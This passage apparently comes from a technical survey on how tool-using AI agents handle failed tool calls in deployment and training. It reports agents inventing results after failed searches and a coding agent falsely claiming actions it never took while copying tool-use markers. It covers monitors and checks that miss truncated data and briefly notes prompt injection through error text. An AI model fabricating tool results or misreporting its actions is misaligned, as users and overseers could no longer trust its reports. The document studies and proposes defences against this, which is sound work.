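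Woo and colleagues compared two placements for failure notices. When the error stayed in the tool result, five of six open models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary failures. When the software instead removed the failed call and described it in the user's message, in a note that began "Note from the tool runtime", the same five models almost always chose the right next action after temporary and fixable errors.

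Removing the failed call had a side effect: Llama models kept calling the tool after permanent errors. Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool error, but in only 2% when the software removed the failed call and added the note. When the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. This arrangement seems the safest default, although it wasn't the best for every model.

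Woo and colleagues also ran a small test of fabrication, in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access and then write a results file. Without the note, the agent wrote the file in 5 of 12 runs and must have made up the contents, because it never received the data. With the note, it reported the access problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test used only two Qwen3 models and six tasks, but it measured the behavior that a failure notice should prevent.

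The software in these experiments had to infer the kind of error from its text. On the ToolMaze benchmark, it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of visible errors and the wrong advice for 3.9%, but it still raised the pass rate on such errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for larger ones. An alternative that was given the exact fault did better still, by 17 to 19 points. The code that runs a tool often has access to the reason for a failure, so it is the best place to record the cause.

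Copying error text into a user message also creates a security risk. A hostile website could put instructions in its error text, and models tend to give user messages more authority than tool results. A developer can reduce the risk by using fixed wording for the notice and leaving the raw error in the tool result.

### A message the user can see

Even if the model receives a clear notice, the user may not. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a setting in which users see only their own messages and the replies that the agent sends without tool calls. A post-tool message is a short message that the model writes where the user can see it, straight after a tool result, saying what came back. For the failed search, it might be:

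> The search for Britney Spears's birthplace failed because the summariser timed out. I haven't read any of the passages, so I'll try again.

To write a visible message about whether a tool call worked, the model has to decide this before it uses the result. The message then stays in the context, which may make the model less likely to write "my search confirms" after a failed search. The user also learns about the failure even if the final answer leaves it out, as long as the interface displays the message. Some interfaces hide text that the agent writes alongside its next tool call.

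Developers can also grade the visible message after a tool call during training, because the model writes the message and software can compare it with the software's record of the call. The message needs its own score because an outcome reward depends only on the final answer.

No published experiment seems to have compared the same agent with and without post-tool messages. The nearest evidence comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who repeated their runs with failing tools after removing the agents' written reasoning. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, honest failures fell by about the same amount, and correct answers barely changed. Fabrication rose in every model and with every type of fault. After partial results, it went from 38% to 52%. Writing something between the tool result and the next action seems to help agents notice bad data.

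This supports post-tool messages only indirectly, because removing the reasoning also removes the agent's planning. An agent that already reasons might also gain little from a second, shorter comment. More reasoning doesn't always help. Yin and colleagues found that training models to reason made them invent tools more often.

A model can also notice a problem without reporting it, as the Qwen3 models in Yang and colleagues' tests often did. A required message might reveal the problem, or the model might omit it there too. The messages would probably reveal explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values, which agents are less likely to question.

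An agent that makes thousands of calls would produce too many of these messages for its user to read. A developer could show only the messages about calls that failed, were incomplete, or changed something, such as by sending an email. The developer should use the status field to choose which messages to show, rather than rely on the model, because a model that misses a failure won't report it.

### Markers that a model learned to copy

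The message an agent writes after a tool call can itself be false. In TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, Avi Cavale, founder of the AI development company Quarterback, describes a coding agent that reported actions it hadn't taken. In one case it wrote "Done — issue #377 is now closed" without calling any tool. The false reports occurred only in long sessions, where the software had compressed earlier steps into short summaries.

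The developers suspected that the model could no longer tell what it had done from what it had only described. They added a text marker to each summarised step that listed the tools the model had used. The model then began writing the markers itself, without calling the tools. The software stored these replies in the compressed history, where they looked just like real ones and gave the model more examples to copy.

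Cavale gives no failure rates and doesn't name the model, so this is only an anecdote. Despite the headline, the case doesn't seem to have involved any training. The model copied a pattern in its context. But reinforcement learning could make the habit permanent, because the model generates the copied markers itself and training would reinforce them in any rollout that scored well.

The developers' solution was to rely on the system's own log of tool calls, which the model can't write to. The software should also check each post-tool message against this log, because after fifty messages that begin "The search worked", a model could write another without searching. When the software compresses old steps, it should copy the tool records from the log, not from the model's account of them.

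*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) attributes most of the fabricated tool use in its tests to the harness, which let the model write a tool call and a final answer in a single response. To prevent some of this fabrication, a harness can stop the model as soon as it has written a call, as Search-R1's does, or reject any answer that follows a call that never ran.

Recognising invented calls by their appearance is less reliable. *AgentAM* (2026) describes an agent that advises on metal 3D printing. Without tools, 80.4% of its runs contained an invented tool call written as ordinary text. A filter that looked for this text and for typical-looking values blocked 620 of 755 answers and replaced them with a message that the values were unavailable. But under a neutral prompt, it caught only 14% of the answers that didn't disclose the problem. A revised version caught 62%.

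*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) checks claims against the log instead. After each tool call, the software creates a signed receipt with details such as the tool's name and the number of results. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. In 1,800 constructed examples, the system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean examples. Basu inserted the errors, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to catch.

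A valid receipt can still contain bad data. If a receipt records zero results, Basu's system accepts a claim that nothing was found. If the software records a summariser timeout as zero results, the check will approve a claim it should reject. The receipt therefore needs the same status field as the failure notice.

### Asking the agent to be honest

The easiest fix is an instruction in the agent's prompt. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. The table compares this honesty prompt with their other tests, all on the same tasks and faults. For the runs without reasoning and the runs with the honesty prompt, the honest-failure rate is calculated by subtracting the other two rates from 100%.

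| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |
| Without written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| With the honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% |
| With the monitor, without its fourth check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% |
| With the full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% |

The prompt removed about a fifth of the fabrications with almost no downside. It helped most when the agent received an explicit error. After a permission error, for example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. The prompt didn't help after partial results, where fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

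A notice attached to a bad tool result can help even when the prompt already contains a general warning. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested agents whose prompt already told them to inspect unexpected tool output, and adding the notices still improved the agents' results.

### A monitor with four checks

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second language model that watches the agent. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was stronger than any of the agents. Once an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice up to five times per run. It might tell the agent to stop repeating a call that will never work, or to look for the data elsewhere. When the agent submits an answer, the system applies four checks:

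1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results, and rejects the answer if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the system asks the agent to restate its result.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the retrieved rows. This happens before the first check can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
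4. A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. An earlier version of the check asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. Comparing values in code works better because the language model often has no way to know whether an answer is true.

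The full monitor reduced fabrication by more than a third and raised correct answers by 10.7 points. The gain in correct answers is unusual among these repairs, and probably comes partly from a stronger model giving advice. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19% to 39% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor lost some correct answers because its third check misread tasks that needed a further step, such as converting a total into another unit.

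The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run to give step-by-step advice, and the agents took about 11 steps. The answer checks added at most one more call. A developer who can't afford the calls for advice could start with the checks in code, though Kaynar and colleagues don't report how well those work alone.

### Why truncated results get through

Even the full monitor reduced fabrication after partial results only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without the fourth check the rate was 40.7%. The monitor gives advice only after an error appears, and a truncated result looks like a success. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted.

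The answer checks have the same weakness. In the sales example, the agent received half the rows and reported a total of 32,000, and code that adds up those rows would get the same total. In the perfume example, a check against the tool results would reject "Houston, Texas", which appears in none of them, but accept "Kentwood, Louisiana", which appears in the truncated summary.

A stronger checking model wouldn't solve this, because it would lack the same data. Jeffries had language models check 46 false answers that agents had written after misleading tool results. When the checkers saw only the tool result, they accepted the answers 96% of the time if asked whether the result supported them, and 98% of the time if asked whether the answers were correct. They rejected all 46 only when Jeffries supplied the missing facts and asked whether the answers were correct.

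The code that shortens a result therefore has to record that it did so, but often it doesn't. Jeffries found that a file-search tool in Hermes, a popular open-source agent, cut matching lines at 500 characters without marking the cut. *Silent Tool Truncation*, on tianpan.co, reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex shortens tool output that exceeds 10 KiB or 256 lines. Codex puts a marker in the text but sets no separate field that other software could check. With such a field, the monitor could treat a truncated result as an error and begin its review.

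A developer can't add this field when an outside service drops data silently. Software can still look for results that break a known pattern, but this works poorly on prose. In a test with faults modelled on real incidents, Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker caught 25 of the 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, for example by putting a number outside its normal range, but only 6 of the 27 hidden in plausible text. A search summary is plausible text, so if part of a page is cut before the summariser receives it, the loss will usually go unnoticed.

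## Handling failed calls during training

When a tool call fails during a training rollout, the developer can have the training software retry the call, discard the rollout, train on part of it, or train on all of it. This choice affects what the agent learns even if the reward stays the same. The developer has to know which calls failed before making it.

### Recording what each call really did

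The model's context is a poor record of failures because a fallback message in it looks like a summary. The code that runs the tool should keep a separate log, hidden from the model, that records each call's true status, the cause of any failure, the number of retries and the exact text the model received.

Unlogged failures can be common. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of a coding agent's early rollouts, which found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox (the isolated computer on which the agent's code runs) rather than the model. Some sandboxes were slow enough to cause timeouts, and some checking programs read the wrong settings and misjudged the agent's work. Adjusting the training algorithm had not been enough to improve the reward.

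Standard tracing software can collect some of this information. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *Reinforcement learning observability and metrics* shows how to record whether each rollout function succeeded and how to trace tool calls separately. But if the summariser's own code catches a timeout and returns a fallback message, a tracer that looks for crashes will probably log a success, so the code that inserts the fallback message has to log the failure.

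### A healthy average reward

The developer can use this log to compare rollouts with and without failures. In the invented training run below, the summariser fails in 20% of rollouts and doesn't recover. The answer rate is the share of those rollouts that end in a definite answer. The rest end in an honest report of the failure.

| Training step | Average reward | Reward with working search | Reward after a failure | Answer rate after a failure | Wrong answers after a failure |
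|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 55% | 45% |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 72% | 58% |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 88% | 71% |
| 300 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 97% | 79% |

All three reward columns rise, including the one for failed searches. That one rises because the agent guesses more often after a failure, while honest reports drop from 45% to 3%. The share of its answers after a failure that are right barely changes, from about 18% at the start to about 19% at the end.

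A rising answer rate can also be a good sign if the agent has learned to retry and the second call works, so the developer should count those rollouts separately. The share of correct answers in them should rise along with the answer rate.

Rollouts with failures also tend to involve harder questions, because hard questions take more calls and any call can fail. If 2% of calls fail independently, about 6% of three-call rollouts contain a failure, compared with 64% of fifty-call rollouts. It is fairer to compare attempts at the same question, or to make a few randomly chosen calls fail on purpose.

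The average advantage after a failed call isn't very informative under GRPO, because it will be negative whenever failures lower the reward. Comparing the average advantage of guesses with that of honest reports is more informative. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, both averages were negative, but the average for guesses was higher.

### Instability after tool calls

Averages can also hide growing instability in a training run. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) recommends comparing each token's probability under the current policy with its probability under a reference policy, using the absolute value of the natural logarithm of their ratio. This value is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and about 0.7 if one is twice the other.

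Microsoft tracks the 95th percentile of this measure, the value that only 5% of tokens exceed, separately for text-only contexts and contexts that follow a tool result. In a small experiment, the 95th percentile grew steadily after tool results but stayed level or fell in text-only contexts. The overall loss, reward and entropy (how varied the model's choices are) showed no matching change.

The proposed explanation is that tool results lead the model into contexts where the reference policy gives its choices very low probabilities. Small changes to the policy then produce large ratios between its probabilities and the reference policy's, and the noise in the update grows with the square of the ratio. Microsoft supports this explanation with the effective sample size, which falls when a few samples carry most of the weight in an update. Restricting the tools' output suppressed the growth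 in extreme ratios, which modestly supports using a fixed format for failure notices.

These diagnostics track instability and can miss fabrication, because a policy could learn to guess after every fallback message without producing extreme ratios. A developer can add a separate measurement for tokens that follow failed calls, but a normal value wouldn't show that the agent is honest.

Instability also doesn't prove that tools are failing. In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Search-R1 with GRPO on its usual fixed document collection. The probability ratio between the current policy and the one that produced the rollouts stayed near 1 at first, then fell sharply towards 0. The reward improved and then declined. Like Deng and colleagues, they attribute the instability partly to GRPO giving every token in a rollout the same advantage.

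### Four ways to treat a failed call

Once the log identifies a failed call, the training software has four main options:

| Treatment | What the agent can learn from the failure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retry behind the scenes | Nothing, if the retry works | Slower rollouts and no practice with failures |
| Drop the rollout | Nothing | Lost data and no practice with failures |
| Keep it, but leave later tokens out of the loss | Nothing about how to respond | Earlier queries still take the blame |
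| Keep it, with a failure notice | To retry or use another source, but also to guess | Noisier training |

#### Retrying behind the scenes

In *WebSailor-V2*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter web research agent partly on the live web. They were concerned that slow or failing services would contaminate the training data, so they put a management layer between the agent and its tools. The layer limits the number of requests per second, stores results for reuse, retries after timeouts and switches to a backup source when necessary. It provides a reduced service for less important failures, and the tools appear stable to the agent.

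Li and colleagues tuned the training method in a simulated environment, built on an offline copy of Wikipedia, before the final run on the live web. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, from 24.4 to 35.3 in English and from 28.3 to 44.1 in Chinese. The researchers think the data and a stable environment probably matter more than the algorithm. But they don't report a run without the management layer, so it is unknown how much the layer contributed to the gain.

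Retrying works best for short, random outages. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three of three attempts fail only 0.1% of the time. Retrying doesn't help if a website blocks the agent, because every attempt will fail. Sometimes the software can fix the cause before it retries. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, gives a sandbox more memory and processing power if it crashed because it had too little. It also adds small random delays so that hundreds of sandboxes don't start at once.

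If a cache saved fallback messages, one brief timeout would affect every later rollout that made the same query. The cache should save only results that the log marks as successful. A reduced service also needs care because it may return a partial result that looks complete.

#### Dropping the rollout

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that logs a reason for every unsuccessful rollout and excludes those that failed because the environment collapsed, for example from a file-system error. Without this filter, the model would get a low score for a failure it didn't cause, which would add noise to the advantages. If more than half of a GRPO group is still valid, the system duplicates valid rollouts to restore the group's size. Otherwise it discards the group.

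Checking only unsuccessful rollouts for failed calls makes sense if a crash rules out success, but a search agent can still guess correctly after a call fails. On the perfume question, this filter would drop the wrong guess, "Houston, Texas", and the honest report of the failure but keep the lucky guess, "McComb, Mississippi", so the only guesses the model trained on would be correct ones. For a search agent, the filter has to use the logged status of the call and ignore the reward.

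A developer might instead remove a failed rollout from the loss but keep its reward in the group average, as *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does with rollouts that run out of tokens or turns. Using this method for failed tools would give the other rollouts undeserved credit. In the earlier group of eight, the four rollouts with working search would keep their advantage of +0.77, largely because their summariser worked. Removing the failed rollouts from the average too would leave four rewards of 1, so every advantage would be 0.

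The filter shouldn't exclude failures that the agent caused. WebSailor-V2 (Li et al.) excludes rollouts that exceed the length limit without an answer, because they give an ambiguous signal, but it gives a negative reward to rollouts with invalid tool calls so that the agent learns to avoid them. The log must therefore record whether a call failed because the query was malformed or because the server timed out.

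Dropping also removes long rollouts more often than short ones, so the training data would shift towards tasks that need little searching.

### What agents lose when tools always work

An agent that never encounters a failed call during training has to improvise when one occurs in use. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this harms performance. The benchmark takes 199 tasks that require a correct tool call and alters them in 22 ways. Six of these are runtime errors, such as a timeout, a rate limit or malformed output. In these cases, the harness returns the error after the model's first call and scores the model's next step, giving full credit for a correct retry.

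The table shows results for four versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last column is normal accuracy minus the drop that Zhou and colleagues report for runtime errors.

| Version | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Supervised training on clean examples | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% |
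| Reinforcement learning on randomised faults | 64.3% | 41.2% |

The supervised model almost never recovered. Reinforcement learning on clean examples did far less damage, but it still made the model worse at handling errors, even though its normal accuracy rose. Accuracy after errors fell from 36.8% to 32.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version and from 34.4% to 33.2% for a small Llama model, though the Llama drop could easily be chance. These results suggest that training with working tools doesn't prepare a model to handle failed calls.

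The model in the last row was not trained on runtime errors either. Zhou and colleagues left them out to test whether training on other faults would help with them. They replaced about 4,000 clean training examples with versions that contained 16 kinds of fault, including typos, duplicate tools with the wrong parameters and misleading tool descriptions. The drop in accuracy after a runtime error shrank from 31.5 to 23.1 points (about 27%). A model trained with half the examples left clean did equally well on runtime errors.

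Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to the model retrying more persistently. Across all six runtime errors, failed tests fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the model made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462.

This improvement doesn't mean the models became more honest. When a model made no second call, it often wrote that the tool seemed to have failed and that the user should try again later. That answer is honest but earns no credit on the benchmark. Retrying was the better choice here because a second call could succeed. If a tool stays broken, a more persistent agent may just make more failed calls.

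### Leaving later tokens out of the loss

The software can also keep the rollout but extend the loss mask to everything the model writes after the failed call. If the summariser fails, the update then neither reinforces a guess such as "McComb, Mississippi" nor penalises an honest report of the failure.

Partial masking still applies the rollout's advantage to the tokens before the failure. If the agent wrongly guesses "Houston, Texas", training makes its good query less likely, even though it was the summariser that failed. If the agent guesses correctly, the query gets credit for an answer it didn't help to find. The mask also prevents the agent from learning to retry. When only the final answer is rewarded, partial masking is therefore little better than dropping the rollout.

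Masking is more useful in supervised training, where there is no advantage to assign. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trains agents to analyse satellite and aerial images, using example rollouts that contain mistakes and recoveries. It masks the mistaken action but keeps the error feedback and the recovery that follows, so the model learns to recover without learning to make the mistake. This improved Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

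A failed search needs a slightly different mask, because the query may have been good. The developer should train on the query and on a sensible recovery, and mask any fabricated text in between.

### Keeping failures in training

An agent can learn to handle failed calls directly if the software keeps them and marks them clearly. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun et al., 2026) measured how such failures affect a 3-billion-parameter model that plans trips. During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning an error that the tool was unavailable. At rates up to 5%, the trained model's success rate hardly changed. At 10%, training was slower and less stable, and the success rate clearly dropped.

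The supervised examples for this task averaged about nine tool calls. At that length, about 62% of rollouts would contain at least one error if 10% of calls failed, compared with 38% at the 5% rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent errors leave the model with too few successful rollouts to learn from.

The model was tested only with working tools, so the experiment shows the harm from training with failed calls but not whether such training helps when tools fail. The error message was also misleading, because it described the tool as unavailable when failures were random and repeating the call would usually have worked. A message that recommended a retry might have done less harm.

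Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, tested their agents under faulty conditions. Their method, NoisyAgent, makes some tool results fail, cuts some short, and adds misleading or redundant content to others. It also makes some user requests vague or inconsistent. At most half the rollouts for each task contain noise. The software tracks the difference in success rate between clean and noisy rollouts, and makes the noise harder and more frequent once that difference falls below 0.05.

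The table shows success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyAgent | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| NoisyAgent without the gradual increase | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Mixing clean and noisy rollouts improved performance under noise without harming it elsewhere. Putting noise in every rollout was worse than using none, which agrees with the drop Wu and colleagues saw at high failure rates. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar gradual method for a much larger project and reports large gains under noise with no loss on standard tests. Both projects involve the Chinese company Meituan, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

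None of these results measures fabrication. An agent could finish more tasks and still invent answers for the ones it can't finish. NoisyAgent combines tool faults with unclear requests, so the gain from tool faults alone is unknown.

NoisyAgent computes advantages separately for clean and noisy rollouts, so the agent doesn't get a lower score just because its tool failed. The agent still has an incentive to guess. In the perfume example, the four failed rollouts would form their own group, and the lucky guess would still be the only one with a positive advantage.

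*The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that agents are less likely to succeed when earlier failures remain in the context, so a short failure notice is better than a long error log. Clear messages don't always make training more effective, however. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes an agent that received explicit error messages after malformed calls instead of having its attempt end. The researchers used this method at test time but saw no meaningful improvement when they tried it during training.

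### Showing the model how to recover

A model can't learn from a response it never tries, so a developer may want to demonstrate recovery from failed calls before reinforcement learning begins. Liu (2026) did this in *ToolRLA* for an assistant that helps financial advisers, based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. About 5% of the 4,200 supervised examples showed recovery from an error. The prompt also listed the available tools, and the software returned a structured error if the model called a tool that didn't exist.

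Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1% after reinforcement learning. Liu doesn't test the demonstrations alone, and the reward also penalised invented tool names, so it is unclear how much the demonstrations contributed. The demonstrations also deal with invalid tool names, which are a different problem from tool failures. The model can correct its own mistake by choosing a real tool, but when a summariser times out, the model has done nothing wrong and may have no way to get the information.

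For a search agent, the demonstrations should include a failed search that the agent retries successfully, one that it works around by opening a page directly, and one that it honestly reports as failed. The failure notices should vary in wording so that the model doesn't learn to respond to one particular phrase.

### Which failures to keep

With an outcome reward, the most useful failures to keep are those the agent can overcome. If retrying leads to the right answer 60% of the time and guessing does so 20% of the time, retrying earns more reward on average, so training on the failure teaches the agent to retry. If the tool stays broken and there is no other source, training on the failure teaches the agent to guess.

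A developer who can't change the reward should therefore retry accidental failures without showing them to the agent, and drop rollouts in which a tool stays broken and the agent has no alternative. The software can add a small number of failures that clear on a second call, each with an accurate notice, to give the agent practice. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest starting with such failures in at most 5% of calls, and fewer for agents that make many calls per task.

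The software should use the fault itself, not whether the agent succeeded, to decide if a failure can be overcome. Otherwise it would again keep lucky guesses and drop honest reports of failure. No published experiment seems to have tested this combination, so the developer should check it by making tools fail on purpose at several points during training.

This approach avoids teaching the agent to guess when nothing can be done, but it doesn't teach the agent to admit failure either. Demonstrations can teach the agent to report failures honestly, but reinforcement learning with an outcome reward may gradually undo this.

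## Rewarding an honest answer when the search failed

Under an outcome reward, an honest report of a failed search scores no higher than a wrong answer. A developer who controls the reward can change this by penalizing wrong answers.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs λ (lambda), and an honest failure earns 0. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − λ(1 − p). Guessing therefore pays only if

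> p > λ / (1 + λ)

Without a penalty, λ is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If λ is 1, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A developer who wants the agent to answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right needs a λ of 4, and a 90% threshold needs a λ of 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models deduct t/(1 − t) points for each mistake, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses and states in the instructions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies an equivalent rule in training as well as testing, but cautions that the incentive doesn't ensure that a model estimates its chance of being right accurately. An agent that overestimates how reliable its memory is will still guess too often after a failed search, at least until training with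 the penalty corrects the overestimate.

The table rescores the four attempts at the perfume question, in all of which the summariser failed.

| Rollout (invented) | Reward, no penalty | Advantage | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses "McComb, Mississippi" | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Guesses "Houston, Texas" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Guesses "New Orleans, Louisiana" | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
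| Reports that the search failed | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

With the penalty, the three guesses have a combined advantage of about −0.30 and the honest report has +0.30, so training now favours honesty on balance. This is because only one guess in three was right, which is below the 50% threshold. If λ were 0.5, the threshold would be exactly one in three and the honest report's advantage would be 0.

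The penalty makes a bigger difference on hard questions. In the earlier example, with one honest report and four guesses that were each 5% likely to be right, about 81% of groups contained no right answer and so produced no update. With a λ of 1, the honest report in those groups gets an advantage of +2.0 and each guess gets −0.5.

The result is less clear if some rollouts in the group had a working search. Adding the four successful rollouts from the earlier group of eight raises the average reward to 0.375. The honest report's advantage drops to −0.44, while the guesses average −0.83. Training still favors the report over a guess, but makes both less likely. *TruthRL* (2025), which uses GRPO with a λ of 1, describes a similar effect, in which abstentions (refusals to answer) became rarer during training in groups that also contained a right answer. That is useful if the model could have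 answered, but not if a timeout made the answer unavailable in that rollout. Comparing failed rollouts only with one another, as NoisyAgent does with its noisy ones, would restore the report's advantage of +0.30.

### An abstention reward for each question

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention instead of penalising errors. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an abstention earns r, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds r. For a fixed r, this is equivalent to the penalty rule. After GRPO's rescaling, an r of 0.5 gives the four rollouts the same advantages as a λ of 1.

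Their method, Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning (AWA-RL), sets r separately for each question:

1. Before this stage of training, they measure how often an ordinary search agent answers the question correctly. This is p, and they raise any value below 0.05 to 0.05.
2. They raise p to the power γ (gamma), a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The base reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, so a lower γ makes abstention less attractive.
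3. During training, they compare the share of abstentions in each batch with the share that the base rewards predict. If the agent abstains too often, r falls towards −1. If it abstains too rarely, r rises towards 1.

With a γ of 0.2, the base reward is about 0.45 for a question the agent gets right 5% of the time, 0.24 at 25%, and 0.02 at 90%. Before the batch adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward on questions with a success rate above roughly 25%. With a γ of 1, this threshold rises to 50%.

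The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO in the Search-R1 environment, after fine-tuning it on 5,000 successful rollouts from a stronger model. They tested it on three sets of questions that require several facts. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. A new metric, RA-F1 (reliability-aware F1), combines the two:

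> RA-F1 = 2 · precision · accuracy / (precision + accuracy)

| Reward for abstaining | Right (accuracy) | Wrong | Abstained | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 0.556 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 0.553 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 0.540 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 0.585 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 0.561 |

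At the setting with the best RA-F1, precision rose by 10.3 points and accuracy fell by 2.3. The model gave almost seven fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost. A fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. The drop in accuracy under AWA-RL came entirely from one question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. On the other two sets, it rose slightly.

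Changing the training questions was less reliable than changing the reward. When the team made 30% of the training questions unanswerable, the fine-tuned model abstained on only 1.8% of test questions. A model without the fine-tuning abstained on 52.2%, and its accuracy fell to 30.5%.

None of these experiments includes a failed call, because the retriever always returned passages. AWA-RL would also need a change to handle one. Suppose the agent answers the perfume question correctly 80% of the time when search works. With a γ of 0.2, the base reward for abstaining is only 0.04, even when the summariser times out. A guess with a 5% chance of being right would still earn more on average than abstaining. The developer would have to estimate p separately for rollouts with a failed call, for example by making the tool fail on purpose during the first step.

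The wording of the abstention also matters. Under AWA-RL's prompt, the agent should reply "not enough information" if it can't answer from the search results. After a timeout, that reply repeats the mistake in the fallback message, since the search may have found plenty of information. Zhai, Liang and Kang argue in *Abstain-R1* that a model should also explain what is missing, and they include that explanation in the reward. For a search agent, the software could compare the explanation with the logged cause of the failure.

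### Models that stop answering

An agent that is rewarded for abstaining may abstain all the time. When the AWA-RL team skipped the fine-tuning and used a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, the model abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. In theory, a reward that small should favour abstaining only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%.

GRPO's rescaling probably contributed. Each group had 16 rollouts. If 15 are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of about +3.9 whether its reward was 0.05 or 0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. A model that is still bad at searching produces many such groups, so it can learn to abstain before it learns to search. If it never searches, it can't learn that searching would earn more reward.

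A model can also stop answering when abstention earns no reward. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Search-R1 models with a reward based on F1, a word-overlap score. Training collapsed, and the share of rollouts with an answer fell sharply while the accuracy of the remaining answers stayed fairly stable. They call this answer avoidance and attribute it to the reward giving 0 to both missing and wrong answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because training was steadier with an exact-match reward, which also gives 0 to both.

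To fix this, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the model didn't search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match rose from 39.1% to 42.9%, slightly above the 42.2% it reached when trained on exact match.

These models were producing nothing at all, which is different from reporting a failure. A developer can distinguish the two by requiring the model to put an honest report between the answer tags and scoring an empty answer lower than that report. This is essential once wrong answers carry a penalty, because an empty answer that still earned 0 would score as well as an honest report and better than most guesses.

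As a further safeguard, the software could reward an agent for admitting failure only if the tool log shows that a call failed and that the agent tried the remaining options. The agent would then earn nothing extra for abstaining after a successful search or after breaking its own query. None of the methods described here includes this check, so it needs testing.

### Paying for evidence

A penalty for wrong answers does not discourage an agent from falsely crediting a right answer to a search, as in "My search confirms McComb, Mississippi". The reward can discourage this only if it depends on what the search returned.

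*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives every retrieved passage an ID. After each tool result, the agent must state in its reasoning whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the passages that helped. This statement resembles a post-tool message, though the user doesn't see it. Code checks that the cited IDs exist and that the agent cites nothing when it judges a result "not helpful".

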